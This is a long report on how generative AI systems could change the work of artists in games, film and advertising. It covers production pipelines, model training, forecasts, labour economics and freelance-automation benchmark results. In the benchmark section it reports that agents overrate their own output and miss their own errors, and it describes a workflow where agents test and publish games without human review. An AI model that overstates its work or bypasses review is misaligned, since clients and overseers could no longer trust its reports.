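# Generative AI and artists' work in games, film and advertising

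## How artists' work is organised, and what generative systems can take over

Artists in games, film and advertising make the characters, backgrounds, effects shots and images that reach an audience, along with many more sketches and rough versions that do not. In these industries, an asset is a finished piece of production material, such as a character model, storyboard frame or banner image. Generative systems (trained models and the software built on them) can now produce images, video, 3D objects, sound and text from instructions, so they can make many kinds of asset. How much of an artist's job they can take over depends on how the job divides between production work and direction work. Production work is the time an artist spends making assets by hand or with conventional software. Direction work is the time someone spends deciding what a project needs, instructing people or systems,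 and selecting and correcting the results.

Much of this work is done by freelancers, who have no permanent employer and work for clients by the day or the project, and by outsourcing firms, whose staff make assets under contract for other studios. In the US, self-employed people held 63 per cent of the 51,900 jobs for special effects artists and animators in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Special Effects Artists and Animators*, which covers games as well as film.

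### A game character

Work on a character begins with its look. A concept artist draws several versions, in the style the studio has chosen for the whole game, until the art director picks one. Many studios keep this stage in-house, as Byas explains in *Game art careers*, so the concept artist is often a salaried employee.

A modeller then turns the drawing into a mesh, a surface made of small polygons. Outside firms do much of this work. Artists at one of them, Liquid Development, where Byas is production director, helped make 30 sets of armour for the multiplayer part of *Halo 5: Guardians*, some of them older designs rebuilt at higher resolution. A texture artist flattens the mesh into a 2D pattern, like a tailor's, and paints colour, roughness and shine onto it. A rigger fits a skeleton inside the mesh and sets how strongly each bone pulls on each part of the surface. Animators move the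 skeleton, either by hand or from motion-capture recordings of actors. Byas says the studio's own animation team usually sets the scope and builds the rig before outside animators join.

Staff artists earn a salary. In May 2025, the median for effects artists and animators employed by US software publishers, a category that includes game publishers, was $127,670. An outsourcing firm typically charges the studio per asset or a monthly rate per artist, and pays its own staff's wages out of that. In a very small studio, one person can do every job. An independent artist teaching in a 2014 MIT OpenCourseWare class listed the specialists in a big studio, then described doing all of their work alone.

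### A film effects shot

For a shot in which a dragon lands beside an actor, concept and storyboard artists first draw the scene, often in a studio's art department, as the trade site befores & afters (2021) describes. A previsualisation artist then builds a rough 3D version to settle the camera position, timing and movement before anyone pays for the final shot. Previsualisation artists are either employed by effects studios or freelance, according to *Previsualisation (previs) artist*, a job profile from ScreenSkills, the British training body for the screen industries.

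The company making a film shops for effects companies, which the trade calls vendors. In VFX Voice's *Catching a Ride on the VFX Vendor-Go-Round* (2024), Kathy Chasen-Hay, who oversees visual effects at Skydance Productions, describes breaking down the script, typically before the film has a director, and sending the breakdown to four or five trusted vendors, who bid against each other. According to the film-crew union IATSE (2023), vendors usually bid shot by shot, but many now quote one flat price for the whole job, which can leave them paying for the extra work when the filmmakers change their minds.

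Inside the vendor, modellers, texture artists, riggers and animators build the dragon much as game artists would. Other artists work on the filmed footage, where they cut the actor out of the background frame by frame (rotoscoping), paint away wires and markers, and reconstruct the camera's movement so that the dragon stays in place in the scene. Large vendors often subcontract these footage jobs, many of them to India. In VFX Voice's *The Indian VFX Industry* (2026), Hitesh Shah, who runs BOT VFX, names Wētā FX and Rodeo FX among its clients for this work. Finally, a compositor combines footage, dragon, shadow and dust into one picture. ScreenSkills describes compositors as either studio employees or freelancers.

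Effects workers' pay depends on whether they work for the production or for a vendor. In IATSE's late 2022 survey, the production's own effects crew typically earned a weekly flat rate, which studios count as 60 hours over five days. Artists at vendors mostly earned an hourly wage with overtime. Both the production's crew and vendors' freelancers leave when the project ends.

### An advertisement

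An advertiser starts with a brief, which sets out the campaign's message, audience and budget. An art director and a copywriter at the agency develop concepts, and the client chooses from sketches or mock-ups. Agency art directors usually earn a salary, but 62 per cent of US art directors across all fields were self-employed in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Art Directors*.

The agency then commissions the picture. An illustrator usually works freelance for a fixed fee, often with a further charge that depends on how widely and how long the client uses the image. For a shoot, the agency hires a production company, which takes on a crew by the hour or the day. The directors' union, the DGA, has a minimum rate of $1,841 a day for a director in the year to November 2026. The union minimum for a scenic artist, who paints sets, is $77.54 an hour, according to the wage charts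 for commercials in IATSE (2025).

After the shoot, the same picture has to be cropped separately for a billboard, a phone screen and a shop's website, with the text in each language. The film may also need a six-second cut, so one idea ends up as dozens of files. Junior designers at the agency, or staff at a specialist production house, do most of this for a salary or a day rate. It is almost entirely production work, because the decisions about the image have already been made.

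### Direction work before AI

Long before generative systems arrived, all three industries had people whose main job was to direct artists' work. Art directors choose which images to use, explain the intended look to the artists, and review and approve their work; the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists films, advertisements and video games among the things they oversee. ScreenSkills' *VFX supervisor* describes the equivalent role at an effects company, held by someone who agrees with the film's director what each shot needs, leads the artists and checks the quality of the results. Productions also hire their own VFX supervisors. Bristol Creative Industries' *VFX Supervisor Role Profile* (2024) describes a project-based post in charge of an in-house team and any outside vendors.

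Much of this direction already happens remotely and in writing. Kiran Prasad, who heads the Mumbai office of the effects company ILM, told VFX Voice that staff there send recordings and questions to San Francisco or Vancouver at the end of the day and have approvals and corrections by the next morning.

The same person often does both kinds of work, though. Compositing supervisors sometimes composite shots themselves, according to ScreenSkills' *Compositing supervisor*. An animator spends part of the week researching references and reworking a scene after comments. A painter makes hundreds of small decisions while painting that no brief covers. People also move into direction from production. Most art directors have spent five or more years in another occupation, and an effects supervisor may well have started out doing rotoscoping. In May 2025 the US median wage was $114,850 for art directors,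 $102,030 for effects artists and animators, and $62,960 for graphic designers.

### How a generative model is trained and steered

Most image and video models are diffusion models. Developers start from an enormous collection of existing pictures with captions, much of it gathered from the web without the artists' permission, to which many artists object. Software adds random noise to a picture in steps until nothing recognisable remains. A neural network takes in the noisy picture, the step number and the caption, and outputs an estimate of the noise. Training consists of making that estimate better, and Wu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *From Visual Synthesis to Interactive Worlds*, a survey of 3D generation, write the quantity to minimise as

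E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

where ε is the noise that the software actually added, x_t is the picture after t steps of noise, c is the caption or other condition, ε_θ is the network's estimate, and E is the average over many examples. After each batch of pictures the software adjusts the network's internal numbers to shrink the error. To make a new picture, the system begins with pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time, with the user's text in place of the caption.

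Video models process a run of frames together, so they also learn movement. Many 3D models apply the same procedure to a compressed representation of a shape, but they have far less training data. Image models are trained on billions of samples, while the largest public collection of 3D objects holds a little over ten million, and their quality is very uneven.

A text prompt gives the least control over a model's output, because a sentence leaves most of a picture unspecified. A reference image specifies more. *DreamCharacter-1* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance system that turns one picture of a character into a textured 3D figure ready for animation, with an optional text prompt for the textures. An artist can also use a sketch to set the pose and composition, and the model supplies the surface detail.

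Fine-tuning means a further, shorter round of training on a small chosen set of pictures. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned an image model on renders under many kinds of lighting so that it removes shadows and highlights from a reference picture. A studio can fine-tune a model on its own past art so that it produces images in the studio's house style. Artists can regenerate one part of a frame and keep the rest, a technique called inpainting. DreamCharacter-1 uses inpainting in three dimensions to fill in surfaces hidden in the reference picture, such as a neck behind long hair.

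### Which technical problems remain

The system starts each generation from fresh noise, so a prompt that produced a good dragon in one shot may produce different horns in the next. Reference images and fine-tuning reduce these differences but do not give the system a fixed record of the dragon. With a conventional 3D model, every camera shows the same object, so the dragon's design stays consistent between shots.

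Generated work can also be hard to edit. Compositors and designers keep the actor, shadow, product and lettering on separate layers, so they can change one without affecting the others when a client comments late. An ordinary image or video model outputs a single flat picture, although some newer ones can split a picture into layers. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues found the same weakness in 3D generation, where most methods produce a complete asset from one prompt, while professional artists revise an asset many times.

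Game engines set the hardest test, since an asset has to work as well as look right. By Wu and colleagues' definition, a production-ready asset needs:

- a clean mesh whose edges follow the way the body bends
- a flat texture pattern with no overlaps
- materials free of painted-in lighting
- a skeleton, if the thing moves
- geometry, materials and skeleton that artists can edit separately
- physics data, such as mass and a simplified shape for collisions.

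*Hunyuan3D Studio* (2025) describes a Tencent system that chains seven stages to turn a text or image prompt into a rigged character, ready to animate and in a form suited to the Unity or Unreal engine. Wu and colleagues report that artists still had to create collision shapes, simplified copies for distant views and physics settings by hand.

DreamCharacter-1, from July 2026, produces higher-quality 3D models, and its remaining limits are fairly specific. It represents a shape as a signed distance field, which gives each point in space a number for its distance to the nearest surface, positive on one side and negative on the other. This method yields closed solids, which suit animation, but it handles open surfaces and very thin details, such as the edge of a cape, poorly. The system may also fail on unusual clothing and styles, because its training data contain few examples of them. For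 ordinary human characters, though, usable geometry is much less of an obstacle than it was. *Generative AI in Game Development* (2025), a synthesis of qualitative studies, lists 3D models as difficult to use in production, but it appeared ten months before DreamCharacter-1, so that finding may already be out of date for such characters.

### How each kind of evidence can mislead

Controlled tests usually judge how an output looks. Wu and colleagues argue that current 3D benchmarks overstate how ready systems are because they leave out mesh structure, rigging and whether the file loads in an engine. Testers also give the system a clear brief, which somebody has to write on a real project. But tests of older models can understate what newer ones can do.

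Online marketplaces record exact prices and dates, but mostly for small jobs between strangers. They don't cover studios' salaried artists or vendors' film contracts, and a fall in listings may only mean that clients have gone elsewhere.

Employment statistics cover whole countries and have large gaps. The Bureau of Labor Statistics collects no pay data from self-employed people, who make up most of the effects artists and animators it counts. Jobs also disappear for many reasons at once. VFX Voice reports that 2,000 effects and animation workers lost theirs when the effects group Technicolor collapsed. Instead of employment statistics, some researchers use an exposure index, which scores how much of an occupation's work an AI system could plausibly do or assist with. In an occupation with a high score, AI might replace workers, help the same people work faster, or not be used at all.

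Survey results depend on who answers. For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) recruited 343 of their 378 participants through online communities and the other 35 through a convention and trusted artists. They warn that an invitation to discuss effects on the workplace may attract people with strong and negative views. A survey of managers can lean towards favourable views.

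Reports from inside an industry give the most detail about how work is done, but the people who produce them have a stake in what they report. Byas, who writes that outside partners are becoming more critical than ever, works for an outsourcing firm. IATSE gathered its figures on pay and conditions while it was trying to organise the workers who supplied them.

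## The forecast that artists will direct generative systems, and the economics behind it

A common forecast is that artists will direct generative systems instead of making every asset themselves. Eric Zhou, a researcher who had recently finished a doctorate at Boston University, made this forecast at an OpenAI event in July 2026. In the transcript, *Artists and AI* (OpenAI, 2026), he describes illustrators moving into a role like a creative director's, in which they prompt a model with an idea, then pick the best pictures it generates and refine them.

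The forecast covers how artists will spend their time but not how many of them will have work. Some people expect the same number of artists to make more, some expect fewer artists to make the same amount, and some expect people with no art training to direct the systems.

### Three versions of the forecast

Jeffrey Katzenberg, a former chair of Walt Disney Studios who later ran DreamWorks Animation, now argues that artists will produce more work. In an essay posted on X on 23 September 2026, he wrote that as costs come down, "more films will get made, not fewer" (Geo News, *Jeffrey Katzenberg says Hollywood must accept AI*, 2026). Two days later, Waxman reported in *Forget Quibi; Jeffrey Katzenberg Is Launching a Next-Gen AI Animation Studio* (2026) that Katzenberg plans to start a studio built around AI tools and expects cheaper production to create jobs. He stands to gain if he is right,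 because his investment firm has backed companies that make AI animation and video tools. In *Katzenberg On AI In Animation, Artist Jobs, And Compensation* (2026), Lang found little in the essay about the artists who would lose their jobs.

Some artists already work this way on a small scale. *This indie dev found a use for AI* (Foley, 2026) reports that HaZ Dulull, an independent developer, used AI to turn his own pixel-art game, *Astro Burn*, into an animated series. Dulull says people still firmly led the project.

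Others expect studios to cut their large crews. In *The End of the Blockbuster* (2025), the business commentator Scott Galloway notes that the credits of *The Fantastic Four: First Steps* list more than 3,000 people. He sees that list as an opportunity for David and Larry Ellison, whose family has become one of the most powerful in Hollywood. This is Galloway's interpretation of the owners' interests, not a plan the Ellisons announced.

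The director Joe Russo's forecast leaves the least room for trained artists. In April 2023 he predicted a fully AI-generated film within two years, and imagined viewers at home asking a streaming service for a romantic comedy starring themselves and Marilyn Monroe. In games, the head of CD Projekt Red, the studio behind *The Witcher*, calls games made entirely with AI "incoming" but doubts that the industry should follow that path (Barovic, 2026, *CDPR chief says games made entirely with AI are 'incoming'*). Zhou makes the milder claim that many people who have ideas for pictures but never had the years to learn the craft can take part once a model handles the execution.

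Some experienced artists and studio heads doubt that direction can be separated from production so easily. Eddie Smith, an artist on the original *Halo* games, worked on an AI-assisted production and later warned studios against relying too heavily on the technology (Hales, 2026, *"AI will make players finish fewer games" says original Halo artist*). He told another outlet, "Unless you know what you're doing, AI is not going to help you" (Gerblick, 2026, *I look at AI almost like a toddler*). Thomas Mahler, who runs Moon Studios, would use AI for repetitive tasks but not for art or storytelling (Palumbo, 2026, *Moon Studios' Thomas Mahler Draws a Clear Line on AI*). Under that approach, artists would hand over only some of their production work.

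Effects companies have also been cautious in public. At a conference in Turin in October 2026, Shawn Walsh of the effects group Cinesite argued for gradual change and said studios would need effects artists "for the foreseeable future" to manage it (Lang, 2026, *Animation And VFX Leaders Discuss AI And Jobs At View Conference*). His forecast covers work during the transition, but not what happens afterwards.

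### How Katzenberg's 2023 prediction fared

Three years before his essay, Katzenberg predicted a much smaller workforce. He spoke at a Bloomberg forum in Singapore on 9 November 2023, according to Bloomberg's *AI will cut cost of animated films by 90%, Jeff Katzenberg says* (2023). "In the good old days", he said, "it took 500 artists five years to make a world-class animated movie". Cartoon Brew's *AI Will Cut Animation Labor And Production Time By 90%* reports that he did not think it would take even 10 per cent of that in three years' time.

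Katzenberg's baseline, a round number from memory, was 500 artists working for five years, or 2,500 artist-years. A literal tenth of that is 250 artist-years, which could mean 50 artists over five years or 500 artists over six months. Katzenberg spoke about people and time, but news reports, including TheWrap's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Says Animated Films Costs Could Plummet 90% With AI*, turned his remark into a prediction about cost.

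The three years ended on 9 November 2026, and the prediction appears not to have come true by then. In September, Lang had written that Katzenberg's earlier predictions had been inaccurate. With less than seven weeks left, Katzenberg was still telling TheWrap what would happen "if barriers and cost come down". Even the planned crew of *Critterz*, an animated feature for which OpenAI's software would do much of the design and rendering, included human artists and voice actors (The Ankler, 2025).

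The two-year period in Russo's prediction ended in April 2025. A year later, *Three Years Ago Today, "Avengers" Director Joe Russo Predicted There Would Be* (Landymore, 2026) found nothing close to an AI-generated blockbuster in cinemas. Russo's prediction was harder to meet than Katzenberg's, which still included a small crew.

Missed forecast dates are weak evidence about the long run. Animated features take years to make, so most of those released in 2026 went into production with much older tools. A film started now may need far fewer artists than one started in 2023, but the credits that would show this won't appear for some time.

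### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

To predict the number of jobs, economists need more than a guess about what the tools can do. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the model that many of them start from. It treats production as a list of tasks, each of which goes to people or to machines, whichever is cheaper among those able to do it. Automation means that a task moves from people to machines. The total pay of a group of workers can then be written as

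W = s × Y

where Y is everything buyers spend on the product and s is the share of it that goes to those workers.

The displacement effect lowers s. If a system paints the textures, the texture artist's pay for that task drops out of the total. The productivity effect works through Y. A cheaper product may sell in larger numbers, and each extra unit still needs people for the tasks that machines have not taken over. New tasks that only people can do can also follow automation, and these raise s again. According to Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025), higher productivity may partly offset the displacement, so the net effect on wages could be positive or negative.

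The effect on artists depends heavily on how much cheaper the system is. When it costs almost as much as the artist it replaces, the artist loses the task but the price of the work barely falls, so buyers have little reason to buy more. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies". On this model, a system that saves studios little money is worse for artists than one that does the same tasks far more cheaply.

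According to Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), about 60 per cent of US employment in 2018 was in specialities that did not exist in 1940. Some new tasks for artists are already visible. Zhou describes people who chain several models together to turn a still image into an animation with storyboards and effects, and he expects studios to want workers who combine that technical knowledge with a trained eye.

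But the people who get the new tasks are often not the people who lost the old ones. In Katzenberg's own example, cinema musicians lost their jobs when recorded sound arrived, and he accepts that those jobs never came back. Sound design and audio engineering developed later, and studios did not necessarily hire a 40-year-old violinist for that work.

### A worked example

Suppose an asset takes artists 100 hours, 20 for direction and 80 for production. A generative system replaces 60 of the production hours, but checking and fixing its output adds 12 hours.

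| Hours per asset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | 20 | 20 |
| Correction | 0 | 12 |
| Production | 80 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 52 |

Direction and correction now take up 32 of the 52 hours, or 62 per cent of the artists' time, up from 20 per cent, so the artists have largely become directors. But if the studio makes the same number of assets as before, it needs 48 per cent fewer hours of work, which means about five full-time artists instead of ten. The same change can therefore shift artists into directing and eliminate jobs.

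For total artist hours to hold steady, output has to rise by a factor of 100/52, or 1.92. Whether buyers want that many more assets depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. If the elasticity ε is constant and the price falls from P₁ to P₂, the quantity grows by a factor of (P₁/P₂)^ε. The elasticity that keeps hours steady is therefore

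ε = ln(1.92) / ln(P₁/P₂)

If artists' time is the whole cost of the product and the buyer gets all the savings, the price falls to 52 per cent of its old level. The two logarithms are then equal, so ε is 1. Artists work more hours than before if the value is above 1, and fewer if it is below 1.

Art is only part of the cost of most finished products. If it is 40 per cent, a 48 per cent cut in artists' hours per product lowers the price by only 0.4 × 48, or 19.2 per cent. The elasticity of demand must then be about 3.1 to keep total artist hours from falling. If it were only 1, buyers would take 24 per cent more and total artist hours would fall by 36 per cent. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, spending on the product would stay the same while the artists' share of it fell from 40 to 26 per cent.

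Which case applies depends on the buyer. For an outsourcing firm that sells character models to game studios, art is nearly the whole cost. The publisher that sells the finished game also pays for programmers, testers and marketing, so cheaper art has much less effect on the price players pay.

The calculation rests on some generous assumptions. One is that the tools are free. Luke Dicken, formerly head of AI at the games publisher Take-Two, says studios are burning through money as they chase each new tool, as Feld (2026), in *Rod Humble and Luke Dicken size up AI's real impact*, reports. Another is full pass-through, meaning that the studio hands all of its savings to the buyer and keeps none as profit. Relaxing either one raises the elasticity that artists need:

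| Case | New price, % of old | Elasticity needed |
|---|---|---|
| Art is the whole cost | 52 | 1.0 |
| The same, but tools cost as much as 10 artist hours per asset | 62 | 1.4 |
| Art is 40% of cost | 80.8 | 3.1 |
| The same, but the studio keeps half the savings | 90.4 | 6.5 |

Constant elasticity is also a strong assumption when output has to almost double. The first few extra games or adverts may find buyers easily, but audiences have limited time, and a campaign needs only so many versions of a banner. However, the example also leaves out that a studio may spend its savings on more characters or richer backgrounds for the same game, which would create work for artists even if the price did not fall and sales did not rise.

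The 60 hours are also an assumption. Controlled tests measure automation rates for whole commissioned projects, and these rates don't translate directly into hours saved on an asset.

The same method shows what it would take for both of Katzenberg's positions to hold. If a film needs a tenth of the artists' time, studios have to make ten times as many films to keep artists' hours steady. With art at 40 per cent of the cost, the price falls by 36 per cent, and the elasticity of demand has to be about 5.2 to produce that increase. Studios could easily make more films and still employ fewer artists.

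### Which skills gain value

The worked example is based on hours, with hourly pay held fixed. Autor and Thompson argue that automation's effect on pay depends on which tasks it removes. Every occupation mixes expert tasks, which need training, with simpler supporting ones. If automation removes the simpler tasks, the remaining job is harder, fewer people qualify for it, and wages rise. If it removes the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so employment grows and wages fall.

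They illustrate this with two clerical jobs that computers changed between 1980 and 2018. Software took over basic bookkeeping from US accounting clerks and left them the difficult reconciliations. The clerks' average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Software took over pricing and tracking from inventory clerks and left them mostly counting and stocking. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, and their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

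To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson compared 303 US occupations over the same period. They rated the expertise each task required by how rare and specialised the words in its official description were, assuming that expert work needs an expert vocabulary. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by about 18 per cent.

The argument implies different outcomes for different artists. An agency art director who also crops banners would lose a chore and keep the difficult decisions. An illustrator whose main skill is painting a convincing face would lose the part of the job that kept competitors out, and many more people could do the remaining work of choosing between generated faces. The argument therefore supports either the forecast of fewer, better-paid artists or the forecast that non-artists will do the directing, depending on which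 skills the systems replace.

Autor and Thompson expect a similar split among software engineers. Senior engineers can leave routine coding to AI and spend more time on design. For junior engineers, writing working code is the expert task, so automating it is likely to lower their pay, though more people may enter the field.

The argument fits artists imperfectly. It assumes that each worker does all the tasks that remain in the occupation, as a bookkeeper might. Effects companies divide the work much more finely, so someone who only does rotoscoping has no harder tasks to concentrate on once a system does the rotoscoping. The model also ranks expertise on a single scale, so that a more expert worker can do everything a less expert one can. But an excellent art director may be unable to rig a character, and someone who rigs characters very well may have poor judgement about colour.

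Employment also depends on demand. Autor and Thompson assume an elasticity above 1 in their model, so higher productivity never reduces employment by itself. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have declined simply because clerks became more productive and employers needed fewer of them. The central question for artists is whether the same could happen to them, as the worked example shows.

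### When people become the bottleneck

A more optimistic argument starts from the steps that people still do. Zhou estimates that AI can get a commercial image to about 75 per cent complete, after which a person has to edit it to meet industry standards. If the earlier work becomes fast and cheap, the human steps limit how much a studio can produce, so studios should compete for people who do them well.

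In the worked example, suppose a later system does all 80 hours of production work and needs no correction. The 20 hours of direction remain, so output per artist hour can rise at most fivefold, however fast the system gets. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. A studio could reach Katzenberg's 90 per cent reduction only if direction and correction together took no more than a tenth of the original hours. In this example, the system would also have to do at least half of the directing.

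High pay doesn't follow automatically, though, because a bottleneck raises wages only when few people can do the work. In *Dream Machine* (2026), the British practitioners Woodbridge and O'Hare argue that technical skill is becoming a utility and that taste and intent will be "the only thing left with commercial leverage". They also note that a teenager with a mid-range graphics card can now make work comparable to a full studio's output in 2020. If millions of people can try directing, those with taste will earn more only if taste is rarer than technical skill was. Zhou offers some support for that, finding that users who leave every creative decision to the model get generic results.

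The share of the work done by people may also shrink. Autor and Thompson recall that teams of people and computers briefly beat both the best people and the best computers at chess and Go, until the computers improved and the human partners added nothing. Something similar could happen to artists who choose between generated images, if systems learn to choose equally well.

Chess, however, has a clear winner. Zhou points out that art has no agreed criteria for success, which makes it harder to train a system to judge its own output. Dicken takes a similar view of games, where he thinks AI makes it easier to avoid mistakes but leaves new ideas to people. This is a good reason to expect the artist's role as director to last longer than the human partner's role did in chess. It applies less well to resizing a banner or cleaning up an effects shot, where a client can say fairly exactly what counts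 as correct.

Companies may also drop human review before machines can do it properly. Rod Humble, who runs the games company Megastructure, spoke at the same event as Dicken and described a workflow in which AI agents write game features, other agents test them, and an automatic process publishes the result. The panel's moderator, Tadhg Kelly, described a team that let agents do so much of the testing that nobody on it had looked at the game. People are a bottleneck only while someone requires their approval, and a studio under pressure to cut costs might drop that requirement.

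### How future directors would learn

Art directors and effects supervisors often start out in production work, and many people in these industries worry that the junior jobs that provide this training will disappear. If directors learn to judge work by producing it, and generative systems take over the junior production jobs, studios will have fewer people to promote in ten years.

Zhou argues that artists develop taste through a certain amount of struggle and pick up knowledge they cannot easily put into words, which is a reason to think the production work matters. Someone who skips that stage may post everything the model makes because they have never learned what to reject. At the Turin conference, Laurens Ehrmann, founder of the effects company The Yard, likewise stressed the need to develop artists' judgement as new tools speed up production.

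In the worked example, a team has the equivalent of eight full-time production artists and two directors. Production artists stay for five years before they are promoted or leave, and directors stay for 20, so each opening for a director has 16 experienced candidates. After automation, with output unchanged, the team has the equivalent of two production artists and 3.2 directors, and each opening has 2.5 candidates. On these numbers, the studio can still fill the job, but it has far less choice and may end up with weaker directors. An outright shortage would require deeper cuts to production jobs.

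Autor and Thompson accept that firms cannot all hire people who gained their experience elsewhere, but they expect new institutions to solve the problem. Doctors learn through residencies, lawyers through clerkships and pilots in flight simulators before they work alone. They argue that if experienced directors become valuable enough, someone will find it worthwhile to train them. An art school could have students spend a year modelling and painting by hand for the same reason that pilots practise emergency landings.

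Another reply is that AI can speed up learning. Autor and Thompson cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which AI tools helped junior customer service agents reach mastery sooner. Young artists could also practise directing much earlier. An animation student who once spent a year on one short film might finish several in that time, and decide the story, framing and pace of each. This practice would help most if judgement comes from making many decisions and seeing the results, rather than from the slow handwork that Zhou describes.

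Both replies leave open who would pay to train juniors. In many countries, a hospital that trains a junior doctor can rely on public money or a long relationship with the doctor, whereas most US effects artists and animators are self-employed and move on when a project ends. A studio that trains a junior for three years may then lose the artist to a competitor, so each studio has a reason to leave training to others. Without shared apprenticeships or a levy on employers, much of the cost would probably fall on young artists, through tuition fees or unpaid practice, and the profession would favour those who can afford it. The problem would first appear in entry-level hiring figures, years before studios ran short of good directors.

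## Controlled tests of AI working alone and with people

The worked example of an artist's time assumed that a generative system could replace 60 of the 80 hours spent on production. Controlled tests give a better idea of what these systems can do. In some, researchers take a job that a professional has already done, give it to an AI agent (a model that plans its own steps and operates software), and compare the results. In others, they have people work with an AI and measure what they produce together.

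### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects in 23 fields for *Remote Labor Index*, the main test of agents working alone. Video, 3D modelling, graphic design and game development are among the largest fields. Most of the projects came from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, who sold the researchers samples of their past work. Together the projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours and cost over $140,000. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but the longest took 450 hours.

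Each project has a written brief, the client's files and the professional's finished work. The agent receives the brief and the files but may not ask questions. In most of the setups at the launch, it could also use separate tools to generate images, speech and video. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4 per cent of the time, and the researchers rechecked every pass.

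When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent, or six projects out of 240. The other five agents managed between 0.8 and 2.1 per cent. Manus also tended to succeed on cheap jobs. The professionals' versions of its six successful projects had cost $1,720 in total, or 1.2 per cent of the collection's value.

The researchers grouped the reasons evaluators wrote for about 400 verdicts. Of the agents' deliverables, 45.6 per cent were of poor quality, 35.7 per cent were incomplete, 17.6 per cent had corrupt or unusable files, and 14.8 per cent were inconsistent from one file to the next. Some had several of these faults. Incomplete work included videos that ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. A typical inconsistency was a house that changed its appearance between 3D views. Agents also failed to notice and fix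 their own mistakes, especially in architecture and game development, where checking the result means looking around it or playing it.

### How the scores have changed

By July 2026 the best automation rate was about six times higher. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives rates of 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Center, which developed the index with the data company Scale AI, originally published a rate of 16.1 per cent for Fable 5. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that figure covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators could finish. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects, its rate would have been 14.6 per cent.

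The leaderboard has no confidence intervals for these rates. If the 240 projects were a random sample of such work, the true rate for Fable 5 would probably lie between 12 and 21 per cent, and the rate for Manus at launch between 1 and 5 per cent. The improvement is therefore much too large to be luck, but the order of the agents at launch depended on one or two projects and could easily have been due to luck.

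Better models account for only part of the rise, because the Center also gave the agents a better setup. At launch, agents spent an average of $2.34 per project and could not spend more than $30. In 2026 each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A separate critic agent checked the work against the brief and sent it back for revision. The Center found the critic especially useful, since agents tend to rate their own output too highly.

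Even with a 15.8 per cent success rate, a client may not save money by trying the agent first. Suppose the client hires a freelancer whenever the agent fails, and the agent is as likely to succeed on expensive jobs as on cheap ones. Trying the agent then saves money on average only if the attempt costs less than 15.8 per cent of the freelancer's price. That is about $32 on a $200 job and $100 on the average job, priced at $633. Most of Fable 5's attempts stayed under the $150 cap, but the client would also need someone to spot the failures.

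An AI system can't yet do that checking reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, tuned it to match human verdicts on older models, and then tested it on newer ones. It passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25 per cent, so people would have rejected at least 65 per cent of what the judge passed. A studio that relied on this judge in the kind of fully automatic workflow Rod Humble described would have shipped mostly unacceptable work. The judge did rank the models in roughly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them.

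Fable 5 still led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* on 23 July 2026. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, for which the evidence comes from other tests. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports that it ranked first across 55 tasks in building interactive 3D scenes, 67 points ahead of the next model. On the usual Elo scale, that lead corresponds to winning about 60 per cent of direct comparisons. However, the benchmark only ranks AI systems against each other, and a client might reject both scenes in a comparison.

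In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. The tasks weren't creative, so this is only indirect evidence about artists' work.

### Results by type of work

Neither Mazeika and colleagues nor the leaderboard gives automation rates by field, but the published examples differ a lot between fields.

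In graphic design, agents had some success from the start. One brief asked for two playful Halloween advertisements for Facebook, using the client's recipe photos and the wording for a 20 per cent sale with a coupon code. Manus completed it to the evaluators' satisfaction in 2025. Such a brief leaves the agent few decisions, and the result is two flat images that nobody has to animate or build on. Agents also produced acceptable logos and made sound effects for a retro video game.

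AI animation has improved but still falls short. In one project, a tree-care company supplied a recorded voice-over and wanted a 60-second animated advertisement in a flat, graphic style. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed this project in 2025. The 2026 models produced smoother movement that matched the voice-over better, but the Center for AI Safety judged that a client would not accept even Fable 5's version.

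In one 3D project, a client wanted to see an engagement ring with a long, pointed marquise-cut stone instead of its rectangular emerald-cut one. The agents had a reference photo and a table of specifications, and had to produce an updated 3D model and realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring looked far better than those of earlier models, but closer inspection showed that the prongs holding the stone were crude, and the work was still not professional.

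GPT-5.5 made a different kind of mistake on a bathroom redesign. It delivered an attractive picture of the room, along with a 3D model that was misshapen and had no surface textures. The picture came from an image generator, not from the 3D model. A client who only wanted to see an idea might have been happy with the picture, but an artist who needed to change the camera angle or replace the tiles would have had to start again.

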